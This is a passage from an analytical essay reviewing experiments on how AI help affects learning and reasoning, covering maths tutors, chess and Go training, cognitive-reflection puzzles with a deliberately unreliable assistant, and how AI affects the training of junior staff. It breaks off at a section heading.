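*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. About 50 classes had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, and the students worked on practice problems. They then sat an exam without books or computers, with problems that each closely resembled one they had practised. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the method in detail.

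The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. The control group had only notes and textbooks. A second group also had a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third group had a guided tutor with the same model and interface but different instructions.

| Average score out of 100 | No AI | Chatbot | Guided tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
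| Exam without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

The chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the guided tutor by 127 per cent. In the exam, students who had practised with the chatbot scored 17 per cent below the control group, a difference of 5.4 points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 10 points. Students who had used the guided tutor did about as well as the control group.

The students misjudged how the AI tools had affected them. Those with the chatbot didn't think they had learnt less than the others, and those with the guided tutor thought it had helped them do better in the exam.

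### What the guided tutor did differently

In one practice problem, students had to find the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. The researchers told the chatbot to help with the problem and follow the student's instructions, so a student who asked for the answer usually got one.

The guided tutor had instructions never to give the full solution. It first asked students to show their work and say where they were stuck. It then offered a small hint, such as a question about the slopes of parallel lines, and gave more help only if the student was still struggling. Teachers had also given it the correct answer, 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0, and likely mistakes, such as taking the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3.

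The chatbot had no answer key and gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time, but its mistakes don't seem to explain the poor exam results. It tended to reason wrongly on some practice problems, yet students lost about as much on the matching exam problems as on the others. During practice, the chatbot's arithmetic slips lowered scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although students who followed the working should have caught more of the slips. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were copying, and students most often asked the chatbot just for the answer.

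Copying made some sense, because practice scores counted towards final grades. The harm might be smaller in a class where only the exam counts.

Unlike the chatbot, the guided tutor gave hints instead of solutions and had the right answers. To separate the effects of these two differences, researchers would need a version that has the answers and reveals them on request. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that the guided tutor more than doubled practice scores but brought no measurable benefit in the exam.

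AI hints can look more useful when the alternative is no help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive mathematics hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the people given ChatGPT's hints learnt significantly more than those given none, though the difference in learning between the ChatGPT and human-tutor groups could be due to chance.

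*How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) describes two five-week trials with 387 high-school physics students. In one of them, AI hints raised the weakest students' results by about 0.67 standard deviations, while ready-made answers from a workbook lowered mid-level students' results by about 0.54. Ready-made answers can evidently hinder practice even when they don't come from AI.

The Turkish exam came at the end of the same session, so it can't show whether the loss lasted. *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment that tested people weeks after they studied new material. Those who had studied with ChatGPT tended to remember less of it.

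### Chess players with a help button

Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who had worked on the mathematics experiment, then joined Stefanos Poulidis in a longer study of what people do when they can choose how much help to take. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that they recruited 216 chess club members, all with at least a year of training. The players trained at home for 12 weeks and received $10, plus bonuses of up to $150.

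Everyone used the same app and played against a chess program set to their own level. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's web page, the app alerted players when a position contained an especially good move, but didn't show them the move. After they played, it either confirmed that they had found the move or showed them what they had missed, with an explanation. One randomly chosen group could also press a button at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

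After the 12 weeks, the players without the button had improved by 64 per cent and those with it by only 30 per cent.

Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that the players with the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the last. Knowledge at Wharton reports that by then they were asking for the best move every three to four moves. They knew this was unwise, and one of them said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When researchers asked what training they would choose in future, 40 per cent picked one with no tips.

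They also completed 24 per cent fewer training games, and many said pressing the button made training feel less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, playing fewer games would alone have cut it from 64 to about 49 per cent. On that assumption, less practice explains a little under half of the gap, and the rest comes from learning less in each game.

The researchers attribute the damage to a loss of productive struggle, the effort of working on a problem that is difficult but within reach. Asking for help did the most damage on positions of that kind and made little difference on very easy or very hard ones. But the players chose when to ask, so this finding is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups.

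The gap remained when the researchers retested the players weeks after training ended, so it probably wasn't caused just by a drop in motivation on the day the players lost the button.

Skill did not protect players, and advanced players came to rely on the button just as beginners did. The button reduced learning much less for players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but even they learnt less with it than without it. Poulidis treats those hours as a measure of motivation, but they may also reflect how much the players practised outside the app, which could have protected them too.

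Everyone in the experiment received AI tips, so it compares two designs for an AI trainer and doesn't show that AI as such harms learning. Students who had no access to the app improved less than either group in the experiment, but that comparison wasn't randomised. People who volunteer for 12 weeks of training are probably keener than those who don't, and the app also gave them many extra games. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that AI models "are already undermining human learning". The mathematics results give this some support, but in the chess experiment even the players with the button improved.

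### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Professional players of the board game Go have been learning from a much stronger machine for years. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, a rating of 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1,285 points lower can expect to win about one game in 1,600.

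Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, asked whether professionals made better decisions once such programs existed. They examined 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, a superhuman program called KataGo picked its own move. It then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move, *w*(AI), and after the move the player really made, *w*(human). With both chances in per cent, the quality of the decision is

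100 − (*w*(AI) − *w*(human))

If KataGo's move gives a 54 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gives 51, the decision scores 97. The score doesn't depend on who won, so a good move counts as good even if the player blundered later. KataGo's estimates are a reasonable standard because it plays far better than any human.

The quality of professionals' moves hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply. The first move in each game that departed from all recorded sequences improved by about 1.1 points on average, and other moves improved by about 0.6. These gains are small for one move, but each player makes about 30 of the moves examined. Professionals can't consult a program during a match, so the scores measure unaided performance.

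To test whether players had improved only by memorising the program's moves, Shin and colleagues looked separately at the 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. These had improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's line. They seem to have learnt something they could use in positions they had never seen.

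The 2023 study has no comparison group, and other things changed after 2016 too. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) uses South Korean players doing compulsory military service as a comparison group. These players had no access to Go programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. But military service also isolated these players from the rest of the Go world, so the lack of programs may not be the only reason for the difference.

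The Korean players improved very little in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, when they could see only the moves it had played. They improved much more after October 2017, when a free program called Leela Zero appeared. It showed candidate moves, each one's estimated chance of winning and how the game might continue. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning and not from its moves alone. That may be right, but players could also use Leela Zero to examine any position, including those where they had made mistakes, and this may have helped them improve.

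Most later studies found that Go players improved. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) examined 749,190 moves and found that players' decisions had improved, especially early in the game, and that their moves matched the program's suggestions more closely.

The improvement came with a loss of variety, which was greatest among the strongest players. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) counted the standard opening patterns that professionals play in the corners of the board. The share made up by the four most common patterns soon rose from 8 to 13 per cent to as much as 37 per cent. A measure of concentration, the sum of each pattern's squared share, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to players choosing evenly among 200 patterns before and 20 after.

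This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' finding that players leave known sequences earlier than before, provided that they abandoned the old openings and then mostly took up the same new ones. Such convergence does little harm in Go, since the new patterns are better. It would be riskier among intelligence analysts, who have no equivalent of KataGo to check whether the answer they settle on is right.

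Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found mostly steady progress over four decades rather than a sudden improvement, with no clear effect so far from the newest programs. Chess players have had very strong programs since the late 1990s, so they may have had less to learn from the newer ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites a study in which training with early chess computers raised ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among lower-rated players.

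### Seeing the answer before or after trying

The Go professionals and the club players with the button both had a machine that could show them the best move and the reasons for it. But a professional has to choose a move in the match before seeing the program's choice. If the two differ, the player can review what they expected to happen and find where it was wrong. A club player who pressed the button first couldn't do this, because they had not formed an expectation to correct.

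At the most important positions, the chess app showed players the best move anyway after they had moved. The button gave them much the same information a little earlier. It also supplied explanations, but these didn't prevent the harm. Players therefore probably need to make an effort and commit to a move before the answer can teach them much.

Go professionals also differ from club players in that they play for a living and know they will play every match unaided. A more direct test would give everyone the button but require half of them to enter a move before it worked.

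The chess experiment can't show how much feedback matters, because both groups received it after their moves. Tsipursky suggests that feedback could explain why customer support agents kept some of their gains when their AI assistant broke down, though nobody has tested this explanation either. An agent who adapts a suggested reply soon sees how the customer reacts and can use that in the next conversation, whereas a student who copies a solution learns only whether it was right.

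### Who sets the limit

The club players wanted to improve and knew they were asking for too much help, but still asked for more. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) present a theoretical model of this kind of temptation. A researcher can do a quick project now or a more valuable one that takes longer. In the model, AI makes success easier for someone with little skill but prevents them from learning by doing. If resisting temptation takes effort, offering AI can leave the researcher worse off even if they never use it. The model also allows for cases in which AI leads people to acquire more skill.

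Hamsa Bastani proposes making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint, or limiting them to a few hints per session. Both seem sensible, but the chess experiment compared only unlimited requests with none. Gentler methods may not be enough. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that steers students towards better ways of asking for help. Test scores rose by 1.9 points for students who used it and by 1.2 for those with an ordinary AI assistant, a difference that could easily be chance.

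Comparing people who ask for a lot of help with people who ask for little is an unreliable way to judge the right limit, because people who find the task hard are more likely to ask. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, against 3.86 for those who had never asked. Some of that gap probably existed before anyone asked for help.

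A final test without AI may also encourage people to limit their use of it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao followed 10,419 users of a website where programmers practise for contests. He looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users with more of these signs gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6 per cent of the average gain. Among newer users who reached an international contest that bans AI, a stronger shift towards the same habits was associated with higher team scores. Yao thinks the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, let through people who use it to support their practice and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. But he couldn't observe AI use directly, and a programmer who was improving without AI would also solve more problems at the first attempt.

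Limiting help can also do harm. When students in the physics trial had to use its recommendation system, the strongest became worse at managing their own learning. People whose software always controls when they get help don't practise deciding that for themselves, and few offices have software that withholds answers.

### How far a game resembles a job

A Go player has all the evidence on the board, a fixed aim and a program that can grade every decision. The player analyses the position, weighs the options and checks the result, but never has to frame the question, gather evidence or decide what matters. School exercises leave out much the same steps. We can therefore learn about analysis from these experiments, but little about the rest of a consultant's or manager's work.

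The consultant advising the chain of shoe shops can still work in the same order as the Go players. Before asking a chatbot how many of a closed shop's customers would move to another branch, the consultant can write down their own estimate and reasons. This takes a few minutes and makes any disagreement with the chatbot easy to see.

A professional Go player who disagrees with KataGo is almost certainly wrong and can start looking for the mistake, but when a consultant disagrees with a chatbot, either could be wrong. A consultant who always gives way may learn the chatbot's mistakes. The guided mathematics tutor avoided this problem only because teachers had given it the answers in advance. Nobody can supply the answers to a new business case, but a firm could use old cases. For example, it could ask consultants to predict how many customers of shops that closed five years ago moved to another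 branch, and then show them the real figures.

The chess app also alerted both groups when a position deserved extra thought, and that kind of help is rare at work. In the Kleding case, nothing alerted BCG's consultants to the decisive remark in the interviews. An AI system could point out such a remark without saying what to conclude, which would leave more of the analysis to people. But they would get less practice in noticing such remarks themselves, and the chess experiment didn't test how much that matters, because everyone trained with alerts.

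Games also give people far more practice than consulting does. A club player makes dozens of decisions in an evening and learns at once which were bad, so both learning and any loss of skill appear much sooner.

KataGo grades moves by the chance of winning, and both players want to win. A training program for consultants might grade recommendations by profit. If the owner of the shoe shops also cares about the twelve jobs, a consultant could practise with the program for months, get steadily better scores and become a worse adviser to that owner.

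## Everyday reasoning when the AI is wrong or taken away

Students and chess players practise to improve, but someone who asks a chatbot to compare two phone contracts usually just wants the answer. In two sets of experiments from 2026, ordinary adults worked on short problems with AI. The AI was sometimes wrong in one set and was taken away partway through in the other.

### A puzzle with a tempting wrong answer

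A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? It costs 5 cents, and the bat costs $1.05. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

This is the best-known question in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people question their first thought. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions of this type, adapted from a reworded version of the test. Some participants could also ask GPT-4o about the question in a chat window. Instructions hidden from participants made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise, with a short explanation either way. For the bat and ball, it might have explained that $1.10 minus $1 leaves 10 cents. Participants could ignore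 the assistant and give their own answer.

Shaw and Nave tested for cognitive surrender, which means accepting an AI's answer uncritically. They use "cognitive offloading" only for cases where people keep thinking about the task themselves.

### How often people followed the assistant

In the first experiment, in a university laboratory, 121 people had no AI and 238 had an AI assistant. Those with the assistant consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong.

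People without AI answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly. People with AI got 71.0 per cent right when the assistant had the right answer and 31.5 per cent when it had the wrong one. The last two figures include questions on which people never opened the chat.

The 80 per cent figure overstates the assistant's influence. Its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway, and people without AI got more than half of the questions wrong. Bad advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and people consulted the assistant on 52.8 per cent of the questions where it was wrong. If the advice affected only those who consulted the assistant, it reduced their right answers by about 27 per 100 consultations (14.3 / 0.528). People accepted a wrong answer in 80 of every 100 consultations, so in about two-thirds of those 80 cases they would probably have been wrong without the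 assistant. This assumes that people who opened the chat would otherwise have done as well as the group without AI.

Access to the assistant also raised people's confidence in their answers, from 65 to 77 per cent. Their average accuracy rose by only about 5 points, so they became more overconfident. People who had received more bad advice were not significantly less confident.

In a second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. Without AI, they answered 33 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 47 per cent for people with no time limit. Those with the time limit consulted the assistant no more often than the others, and were no more likely to follow its wrong advice when they did. Lindebaum and colleagues' model of managers would instead predict that people in a hurry rely more on AI.

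### What payment and feedback changed

A third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether people would question the assistant more if they had a reason to. One group received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and was told after every question whether the answer was right. The other group received no rewards or feedback. Everyone had the assistant for all but one question, which was used to measure how well they did without it.

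| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong advice rejected after consulting the AI | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People who received payment and feedback were twice as likely to reject wrong advice and slightly more likely to accept right advice. They became better at telling the two apart, whereas general suspicion of the AI would have made them reject more of both.

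Even with payment and feedback, people accepted more than half of the wrong advice. They were about 19 points less accurate with a wrong AI than unaided, compared with about 12 points without payment and feedback, though the difference between those gaps could be chance. Payment and feedback helped people do better with bad advice mainly because they did better overall. Shaw and Nave always combined the two, so it is unclear which of them helped.

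Accuracy scores also don't show when a person would have done best to give no answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice become less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. A client can respond to "I don't know" by, for example, paying for more research, but may simply act on a confident wrong answer.

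### Surrender or sensible reliance

People accept most of what they know from sources they don't check, and are usually right to. A traveller who takes a departure time from the railway's website hasn't given up thinking. Sensible reliance depends on how often the source has been right about this sort of question, how serious a mistake would be and how easy the answer is to check. Someone who surrenders accepts the answer regardless of all three.

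The consultant advising the chain of shoe shops can reasonably let a chatbot add up nine rents if it has always added correctly and the accounts would expose a mistake. The consultant has neither reason to trust its forecast of how many customers will move to another branch.

Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to a better source can be the best choice. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave says that it makes sense to surrender to an AI when it is right. But people have to decide whether to rely on an answer before they know whether it is right, so they can only go by how often the source is right.

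By that standard, the participants did nothing foolish overall. If the assistant is right on a share *p* of questions and people behave as they did in the first experiment, their accuracy is 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) per cent. This exceeds the 45.8 per cent they managed without AI whenever *p* is above about 36 per cent. With the rigged assistant, which was right half the time, their accuracy was about 51 per cent. With one that is right 95 per cent of the time, it would be 69 per cent. Checking each answer would have been better still, since adding up the price of a bat and a ball takes only a few seconds, but in the first two experiments people earned nothing extra for a correct answer.

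The experiments can't distinguish surrender from sensible reliance because they mainly record people's answers, not how they reached them. Shaw and Nave counted every wrong answer adopted from the assistant as surrender, and people adopted one in 73 per cent of the consultations where the assistant was wrong. A person who worked on the puzzle, arrived at 10 cents and then saw the assistant agree would count as having surrendered. So would a person who had used ChatGPT for two years and had good reason to think it could do simple arithmetic.

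Shaw and Nave argue that feedback helps to separate sensible deference from surrender, because people who rely on the AI for its accuracy should defer to it less once they see it fail. They did defer less, which suggests that at least some of the original deference was sensible. The rest may not have been surrender either, since people had only a few questions on which to revise their opinion of the AI. Suppose someone has seen it answer 95 of 100 earlier questions correctly. After two failures in four new questions, its record is 97 out of 104, or 93 per cent. A careful person might also suspect, though, that these puzzles were unusually hard for it.

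A better experiment would truthfully tell one randomly chosen group that the assistant is right 95 per cent of the time and another that it is right 50 per cent of the time. Sensible people in the second group would check its answers far more often. If both groups followed it equally often, that would be much stronger evidence of surrender.

### Solving fractions after the AI has gone

Shaw and Nave studied people while they had an AI to consult. Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online to see what happens once people no longer have one.

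In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 12 steadily harder fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and one fewer practice problem. In the third, 201 people answered questions about pairs of short texts from practice material for an American university entrance test. They answered five with or without AI, then three alone.

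The table shows how people did on the last three problems, after exclusions.

| Experiment | People: AI / comparison | Solved: AI / comparison | Skipped: AI / comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 185 / 120 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Second, fractions | 308 / 277 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Third, reading | 85 / 83 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, though the difference in the second experiment could be due to chance. The second experiment gives the better estimate for fractions because it corrected the uneven exclusions in the first. The gap in solving was 6 points in the second experiment, compared with 17 in the first.

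Giving up explains only part of the first gap. Liu and colleagues counted a skipped problem as unsolved. Of the problems they attempted, the AI group solved about 71 per cent and the comparison group about 83 per cent. If the AI group had skipped problems only as often as the comparison group, and had solved the extra ones at its usual rate, it would have solved about 63 per cent of all problems instead of 57. The rest of the gap came from mistakes, which could reflect careless work or a lack of recent practice.

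In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the comparison group.

This is weak evidence for asking for hints, because people chose for themselves how to use the AI. The 37 people who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89 per cent. The comparison group, which had no AI, solved 77 per cent, so the people who ignored the AI were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The groups had done about equally well on the three opening problems, but three problems are too few to reveal moderate differences in ability.

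### What ten minutes can show

The participants had learnt fractions at school, and many had probably not worked one out by hand for months or years before the experiment. Another ten minutes without practice can hardly have made them lose the skill.

The comparison group, meanwhile, had just worked through 11 or 12 problems by hand and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the three final fraction problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was an exact repeat of an earlier one. Some of the gap may therefore come from the comparison group improving rather than the AI group getting worse.

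The AI could also have changed people's expectations. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to see that pace as normal, so working alone feels harder. They add that people who rarely work alone don't find out what they are capable of. Either effect could make someone give up sooner, and both could appear within minutes.

Participants also had little reason to try. They received a flat fee of $2.60 or $3.40 however many problems they solved, and half of them had just lost access to an AI that did the work for them. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, also online, payment and feedback raised unaided accuracy from 42 to 64 per cent. Liu and colleagues could check for this effect by paying people for each correct answer in the final test. If the gap closed, the AI would have reduced people's effort but not their ability.

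The researchers could also repeat the test the next day. They tested people only immediately after removing the AI, and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. They warn that the effects of daily use over months or years could be profound if their findings hold for longer periods. That is possible, but people might also get used to switching between working with AI and working without it. The chess players who still lagged weeks after training are better evidence of a lasting effect, though they had trained for 12 weeks.

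A temporary drop in effort can still do harm. A consultant who has to read a lease without the usual chatbot and gives up at page ten may miss an important clause. Someone who gives up every time gets no practice and may eventually lose the skill.

### Brain activity and surveys

People who worry about AI's effect on thinking often cite weaker evidence than these experiments. For *Your brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. Activity in different parts of the brain was less closely connected in those who used ChatGPT. New Scientist wrote of evidence that over-reliance on AI while learning "reduces brain connectivity". But a brain can work less during a task without being damaged, as legs do on an escalator. The sample was also small, as Liu and colleagues point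 out.

Two surveys have a different weakness, as neither can show whether AI use or weaker critical thinking came first. People who dislike hard thinking may be quicker to turn to AI. The Quantum Record's *Research Highlights Benefits of AI Literacy and Questioning Outputs* describes a survey by Michael Gerlich in which frequent AI users had lower critical-thinking scores, especially if they were young. The other survey, *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave people seven reasoning questions, including the bat-and-ball problem. People with lower critical-thinking scores were more likely to agree that AI had reduced their patience to struggle with problems.

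Shaw and Nave's first experiment offers some support for that explanation. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking consulted the assistant less and did better when it was wrong. A survey of these people would have shown that frequent users reasoned worse, even if AI had not made anyone's reasoning worse.

In a survey published in 2025 by Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, knowledge workers reported making less mental effort when they used AI. Most people use tools to save effort, and the researchers did not test whether the workers could still do the work without AI.

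People's fears are no better a measure. In an Anthropic study with more than 80,000 responses, described by TIME (2026), students, teachers and academics were particularly likely to worry that their minds would weaken. Tradespeople hardly mentioned this worry, though like those groups they often said that AI had helped them learn.

There is very little evidence over longer periods. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times in six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52 to 96 per cent. Accuracy ranged from 95 per cent on a simple percentage problem to 48 per cent on a complicated optimisation problem, a difference between problems rather than a decline over time. Only 21 to 36 people took part in each round, some of them new, and there was no comparison group. *A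 Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) covers more than 500 studies but still describes the erosion of higher-order thinking by generative AI as a hypothesis.

### Learned skills and basic abilities

In *Is AI making us stupid?*, a short review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) answer the question of lasting harm differently for skills and for basic cognitive abilities. Their co-author Risko helped to define cognitive offloading in 2016. A skill is something people learn to do, such as arithmetic or flying an aircraft. Basic abilities are general capacities that many skills draw on, such as selective attention and working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it.

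Cash and colleagues expect AI to weaken skills when people hand over the whole task, because people need practice to acquire and keep skills. They cite the Polish doctors and the Turkish students who practised with a chatbot, though the doctors may not have lost any skill.

People can also fail to acquire knowledge. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment by Melumad and Yun (2025) in which people read about a topic using either Google or an AI, then wrote advice for a friend without help. The AI users spent less time learning and learnt less, and readers found their advice less helpful. The Google users had to open several pages and combine what they found, while the AI did that for its users.

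Cash and colleagues argue that basic abilities are probably harder to damage because they are so hard to improve. People who train on memory or attention exercises get better at those exercises but rarely at anything else. When training does help more widely, the benefit seems to come mainly from using the same mental resources more efficiently. If years of practice barely improve a person's working memory, handing some tasks to a chatbot may not weaken it much.

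This expectation is reasonable but doesn't strictly follow. Training studies add exercises to a life already full of mental work, so they can't show what happens when much of that work disappears. Similarly, extra vitamins do little for someone who already eats well, but a lack of vitamins causes illness.

Cash and colleagues note that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, so these are not completely fixed. They leave open whether decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could have a similar influence. A child who uses AI for every piece of homework may miss some of the benefits of schooling that an adult who starts using it at 40 has already had.

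If basic abilities do hold up, people who lose a skill should be able to relearn it. The Finnish accountants did, though it took them about two years. But a consultant spotting an odd figure in a client's accounts and an analyst thinking of a fourth explanation for a troop movement both use learned skills, and a good working memory won't replace those skills when they're needed.

Willingness to keep trying may matter more than either skills in this sense or basic abilities. Cash and colleagues list AI's effect on people's attitude to thinking among their open questions. The accountants recovered by teaching themselves the job again, but people who had come to expect an answer in seconds might not have done so.

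## Junior staff who no longer do the work that trained their seniors

Consultants usually learn to spot an odd figure in a client's accounts by working through many sets of accounts as juniors, with a senior correcting their mistakes. AI can now do much of that work. Seniors who already have the skill may lose little by handing the work over, but juniors still need a way to learn the skill.

### How routine work teaches judgement

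Suppose the firm advising the chain of shoe shops asks a new graduate to put the nine shops' monthly sales into one table. The graduate reports that sales at one shop fell by a third in March. A senior colleague asks whether the shop was open all month, so the graduate rings the manager and finds that it closed for ten days for a refit. Compiling the table is routine work that software could have done, but the graduate has learned from it to ask what happened before treating a fall in sales as a fall in demand.

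In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) describes how junior staff gain tacit knowledge, practical skill that people can use but can't fully write down, by working with seniors. Junior bankers, for example, fill in standard financial models and see how a senior chooses the model, notices an anomaly and turns the result into advice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that juniors working beside experts learn which information to ignore, and that they need this skill to check AI's work.

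*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a study of software engineers, draws on two theories of learning. Lave and Wenger argued that newcomers become competent by taking part in real work, starting with tasks where mistakes do little harm. Kapur's theory of productive failure is that the conditions that produce the best work now may not produce the most learning. If a graduate hands in a flawless table made by AI, the senior has nothing to correct and so no reason to explain anything.

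Some evidence suggests that junior staff benefit from working near experienced people. Ide cites a 2026 study in which Emanuel and colleagues used office closures and later return-to-office orders at a large American company to examine the effects of working in the same place. Younger engineers who worked alongside experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code, and other employers were more likely to hire them away. The study supports the value of feedback, but it doesn't show that the engineers had to be doing routine work to benefit from it.

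Automating the same task can therefore be safe for an expert but harmful to a beginner's training. A senior who has compiled fifty sales tables will probably notice if an AI system ignores the ten days of closure, while a beginner wouldn't know to look. A senior usually decides whether to automate the task and may underestimate the harm because it falls on someone else. Some junior work, such as photocopying, teaches very little and doesn't need to be preserved for training.

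There is little direct evidence on juniors at work. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters whose AI tools wrote job requirements, drew up interview questions and summarised candidates. They concluded that recruiters were losing skills, juniors most of all. But only two of the 22 reported less than four years' experience (six gave no figure), and the researchers did not test how well the recruiters chose candidates without AI. Some of the juniors may also never have had the skills they were said to be losing.

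### A firm that would rather not train

Suppose a firm spends 20 more when a junior does the work by hand than when AI does it, and later saves 30 because the junior has learnt to catch errors. If the junior is certain to stay, the firm gains 10. If the junior stays with probability *p*, the firm gains 30*p* − 20 on average, so it will train the junior only if *p* is above two-thirds. If the junior has an even chance of staying, the firm expects to lose 5.

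A junior who leaves takes the skill with them. If they catch as many errors for the new employer, society still gains 10, but the firm that paid the 20 gets nothing back. The economist Gary Becker identified this poaching problem in general training, which is equally useful to other employers.

The two-thirds threshold is optimistic, because a trained junior can use a rival's offer to ask for more money. If the firm has to raise the junior's pay by 10, it keeps 20 of the 30 and breaks even only if the junior is certain to stay.

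Before AI, firms often avoided the problem of how to pay for training junior staff, because somebody had to do the routine work anyway. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano, gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The fees cover the associate's salary, and the associate learns on the job. AI has made it cheaper to get the contracts reviewed without the associate, even though teaching the associate is no more expensive than before.

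### Could juniors pay for their own training?

Training also benefits the junior, who might accept lower starting pay to get it. If the junior has an even chance of staying, a pay cut of 5 would let the firm break even. If a new employer would pay the junior the full 30 that the skill is worth, the junior would gain 15 on average. Any cut between 5 and 15 would then leave both better off.

Many graduates can't afford such a cut because they have rent to pay and few savings. They can't easily borrow the money either, since a bank can't repossess a skill if the borrower fails to pay. Minimum-wage laws also limit how little a firm can offer.

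Juniors at the most sought-after firms already earn their training in another way, by working very long hours for their salaries. Ide reports that junior investment bankers routinely work 100 to 110 hours a week, and that McKinsey and BCG accept about 1 per cent of applicants or fewer. Ide takes this as a sign that more people want to learn from the best experts than can get a place in exchange for their work, though firms also reject applicants because they want the most able ones. If AI does the routine work, those long hours become much less valuable to the firm.

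The firm and the junior also have trouble agreeing on a deal. The firm could cut the junior's pay as agreed and then tell the junior to use AI anyway. A new employer can't easily tell a candidate who catches errors from one whose AI system produces tidy work. If it pays only 8 extra for that skill, a junior with an even chance of leaving expects to gain 4, less than the 5 the current firm needs.

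Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) suggests that firms could require trained juniors to stay for a time on lower pay, or that governments could provide grants or loans. But a government can't easily tell which firms need a grant and which would train their juniors anyway. Silicon Continent mentions a Singaporean scheme that refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs for certified training, and proposes that competing firms share the cost of training.

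### When AI does the first years of the job

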